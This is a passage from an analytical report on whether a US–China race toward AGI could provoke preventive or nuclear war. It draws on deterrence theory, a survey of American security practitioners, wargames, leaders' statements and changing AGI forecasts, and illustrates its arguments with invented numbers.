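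The weaker state's precautions could also start a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are less confident that their weapons would survive an attack. They may plan to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles, or let local commanders decide. *Against racing to AGI* adds that they would have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every five years. If the chance that leaders respond by launching rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the yearly risk of nuclear war from this cause rises from 0.02% to 0.2%, even if the enemy is no more able to carry out a first strike than before.

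Some ways of protecting weapons carry similar risks. Launchers that drive faster will have more accidents, and submarines that communicate less to avoid detection are harder to control.

Even if deterrence fails completely, the weaker state might give in without a war. Suppose AGI gives the stronger state a 99% chance of winning, with losses worth only 1% of what is in dispute. It will insist on at least 98%, and a rival facing ruin may hand over everything. But a stronger state with little to fear also has little reason to avoid force. Pimpale argues that accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would remove one of the moral restraints on using them.

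The years before a nuclear deterrent failed would probably be more dangerous than the failure itself. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would still have working weapons and a reason to act before they became useless, though it would have to accept nuclear retaliation.

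## What leaders and security practitioners believe about AGI

Leaders launch preventive attacks only if they expect, rightly or wrongly, a shift in power, so the risk of war depends partly on what they think AGI will do. There is little evidence of what they think, and most of it is American.

### Strategic reality and perception

Kreps and colleagues' collection credits Karl Mueller with distinguishing strategic reality, which is what AGI could do for the state that had it, from strategic perception, which is what leaders expect it to do. Mueller argues that two things have to happen before an AI race causes a war. First, the race has to give leaders a new motive to use force, such as insecurity or a feeling of invincibility. Then deterrence has to fail, meaning that leaders decide force is a good idea despite its risks. Leaders could be wrong at either step.

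Mueller lists four things enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: weapons that no rival can defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and control of information that could be used to manipulate a rival's politics. Fearon's arguments about submarines and decoys are good reasons to doubt the first two. But those arguments would not prevent a war if leaders in Beijing had never heard them or found them unconvincing.

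Other beliefs would make an attack less likely. If Chinese leaders expected the Americans to build AGI first but China to make better use of it, they would rather steal the technology than destroy it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller advises a state that is ahead to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He acknowledges that the American government has much less influence over these expectations than companies that attract investors by raising them.

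Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in other disputes, unless leaders believe AI makes the world much more dangerous. This is a large exception, because people who worry about a war over AGI expect leaders to believe exactly that.

### The years before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, what those rivals intend or what would provoke them, so states tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

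Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer, as long as governments can see roughly how their rivals are doing, for example from published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She expects AGI, once it exists, to help leaders avoid misjudging each other. It could trace how a blockade would affect a country's domestic politics, or estimate the chance that a proxy war would spread. If rival governments used similar simulations, their forecasts might converge, which under Blainey's theory would make war less likely.

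The comparison with the early Cold War is weaker than it looks because both superpowers also put more of their missiles in silos and on submarines after 1962, which reduced the fear of a first strike. A faster race could also bring a faster shift in power, which is more dangerous in the bargaining model. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states fight fewer wars over power shifts when they are unsure how power will change, so making progress more visible could remove a reason to wait rather than fight.

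Whether racing lowers the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uncertain period lasts ten years with a 0.5% risk of war each year, for a total of about 5%. If a race cuts the period to two years but raises the yearly risk to 2%, the total falls to about 4%. If the race instead raises the yearly risk to 3%, the total rises to about 6%.

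Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the collection that speed itself is dangerous, because competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He also thinks the pace and complexity of change will make international crises likely. He and Kreps disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race might still leave governments a decade to adjust. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

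### A survey of American practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals and former senior officials.

Asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32% of respondents were unsure, 23% expected new conflict between great powers, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change. Asked about the United States and China, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between them, 7% thought it would reduce it, and 27% were uncertain. The other 12% generally said it would depend on things like which country was ahead.

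These two results are compatible, since a person can think AI would make a clash over Taiwan harder to control and still think war is unlikely. The escalation question also asked only about the direction of the change, so someone who expected the risk to rise from 1% to 1.1% would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to rise to 10%. Still, only 15% chose the answer closest to the conduct claim, which suggests that few of these practitioners are confident AI will leave the risk of conflict as it is.

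The respondents' median guess was that AGI would arrive in 2032 and superintelligence in 2038, though 20 people said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and the same share were skeptical. This disagreement is a problem for Kreps's proposal, because rivals cannot agree on how close AGI is if the signs are unreliable. Several respondents rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence, and some suspected companies of defining them to attract investment.

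The risk of using AI in the military that respondents ranked highest was that it would speed up operations beyond what commanders could control. The loss of American technological superiority ranked third. The respondents seem to worry about losing control in a crisis at least as much as about falling behind.

The sample has several weaknesses:

- The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks, and fewer than a third completed the survey. People who already thought AI was important were probably more likely to take part.
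- The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.
- Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 23% who expected new great-power conflict. The order of the three smaller answers therefore means little, although the gap between 54% and 7% is far too large to be a sampling error.
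- Everyone who took part was based in the United States, so the survey reveals nothing about what Chinese officials believe.

### What people do when they believe in a lead

Exercises can add to surveys of what people expect by showing how those expectations affect their choices. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players advise the American president in an imaginary crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes them as two-hour sessions meant to improve preparedness, not to predict what will happen.

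Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of one scenario. It begins when American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The players have to judge whether each claim is believable.

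Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

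An aggressive response could mean speeding up American AI rather than attacking. Players often proposed investing money and relaxing energy regulations, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data.

The exercises also cannot show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Hawkish people may be more likely both to believe in the advantage and to recommend tough measures. In a better test, researchers would tell some groups that rivals would catch up within months and others that they never would, much as Lin-Greenberg's wargames varied whether a lost aircraft had a crew.

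Intelligence Rising is a game about governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that players who saw their governments falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". But players have to accept that such AI is possible, and they face no real consequences if they lose an imaginary war. The game is therefore better evidence about what leaders might do if they expected a huge shift in power than about whether they will expect one.

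### What American and Chinese leaders have said

Since September 2026, American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI more often, but mostly about keeping it under control. After a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

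Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

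In September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But by early November, he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

These statements are weak evidence of how either president thinks AGI would affect the balance of power. Trump clearly does not want to fall behind, but a president could feel that way for economic reasons, without expecting the winner of the race to gain a decisive military advantage. A leader who did expect one would have a good reason not to say so, since doing so would alarm the other side. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions might prevent some accidents, but it would not stop a preventive war, because humans would decide to start it.

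### How forecasts moved in November

In November 2026, some prominent forecasters began to expect AGI much sooner. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had written that their forecasts had barely changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than trade the AI for a team of the world's best. Before the November update, even the member of the group who expected such an AI soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

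They changed their minds because of an estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes others who shortened their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the defense publication Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

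In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's estimate is about how fast AI is automating AI research. An AI that was superhuman at that job might still need data from many other fields to match the best experts in them, and collecting it could take years. This objection is fair and matters for the risk of war. AI that is good only at AI research does not yet let a state overpower anyone, though the state's rivals might expect military power to follow soon and attack first.

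Superforecasters have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, but they have been bad at predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the progress most, AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters may therefore be the right people to ask whether a power shift would lead to war, but not whether AGI will cause such a shift.

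### Two reasons for a low estimate

An estimate of the risk of war combines both questions. Let s be the chance that leaders come to fear a large shift in power from AGI, w₁ the risk of a great-power war over some period if they do, and w₀ the risk if they do not. The total risk is

s × w₁ + (1 − s) × w₀.

The table shows three people who agree that the risk is 3% without such a fear. All the numbers are invented.

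| | Chance of a feared shift | Risk of war with it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AGI will shift power | 10% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Expects the shift and fears war | 80% | 9% | 7.8% |
| Expects the shift but trusts deterrence | 80% | 4% | 3.8% |

The person who doubts AGI and the person who trusts deterrence give almost the same estimate of the risk of war, 3.6% and 3.8%, and would probably be on the same side in a debate. But they should react very differently to new evidence. If both decided that a feared shift was 95% likely, the doubter's estimate would rise to 8.7% and the other person's to only about 4%. If they instead learned that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and both raised their estimates of the risk of war after a feared shift to 20%, the doubter's overall estimate would rise to only 4.7%, while the other person's would rise to 16.6%.

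The survey's headline figures do not distinguish between these two views. A practitioner who expected no significant change in conflict may have thought that AGI was decades away, or that it would arrive by 2030 but nuclear weapons would still prevent war.

Specialists who write about AGI use both kinds of argument. Mazarr mainly doubts the shift in power, while Fearon mainly trusts deterrence. Mueller relies on both. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. He also believes leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war.

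The November forecasts weaken the arguments that AGI is far away, but they do not directly affect the arguments about deterrence. They make a feared shift in power more likely only if leaders believe them.
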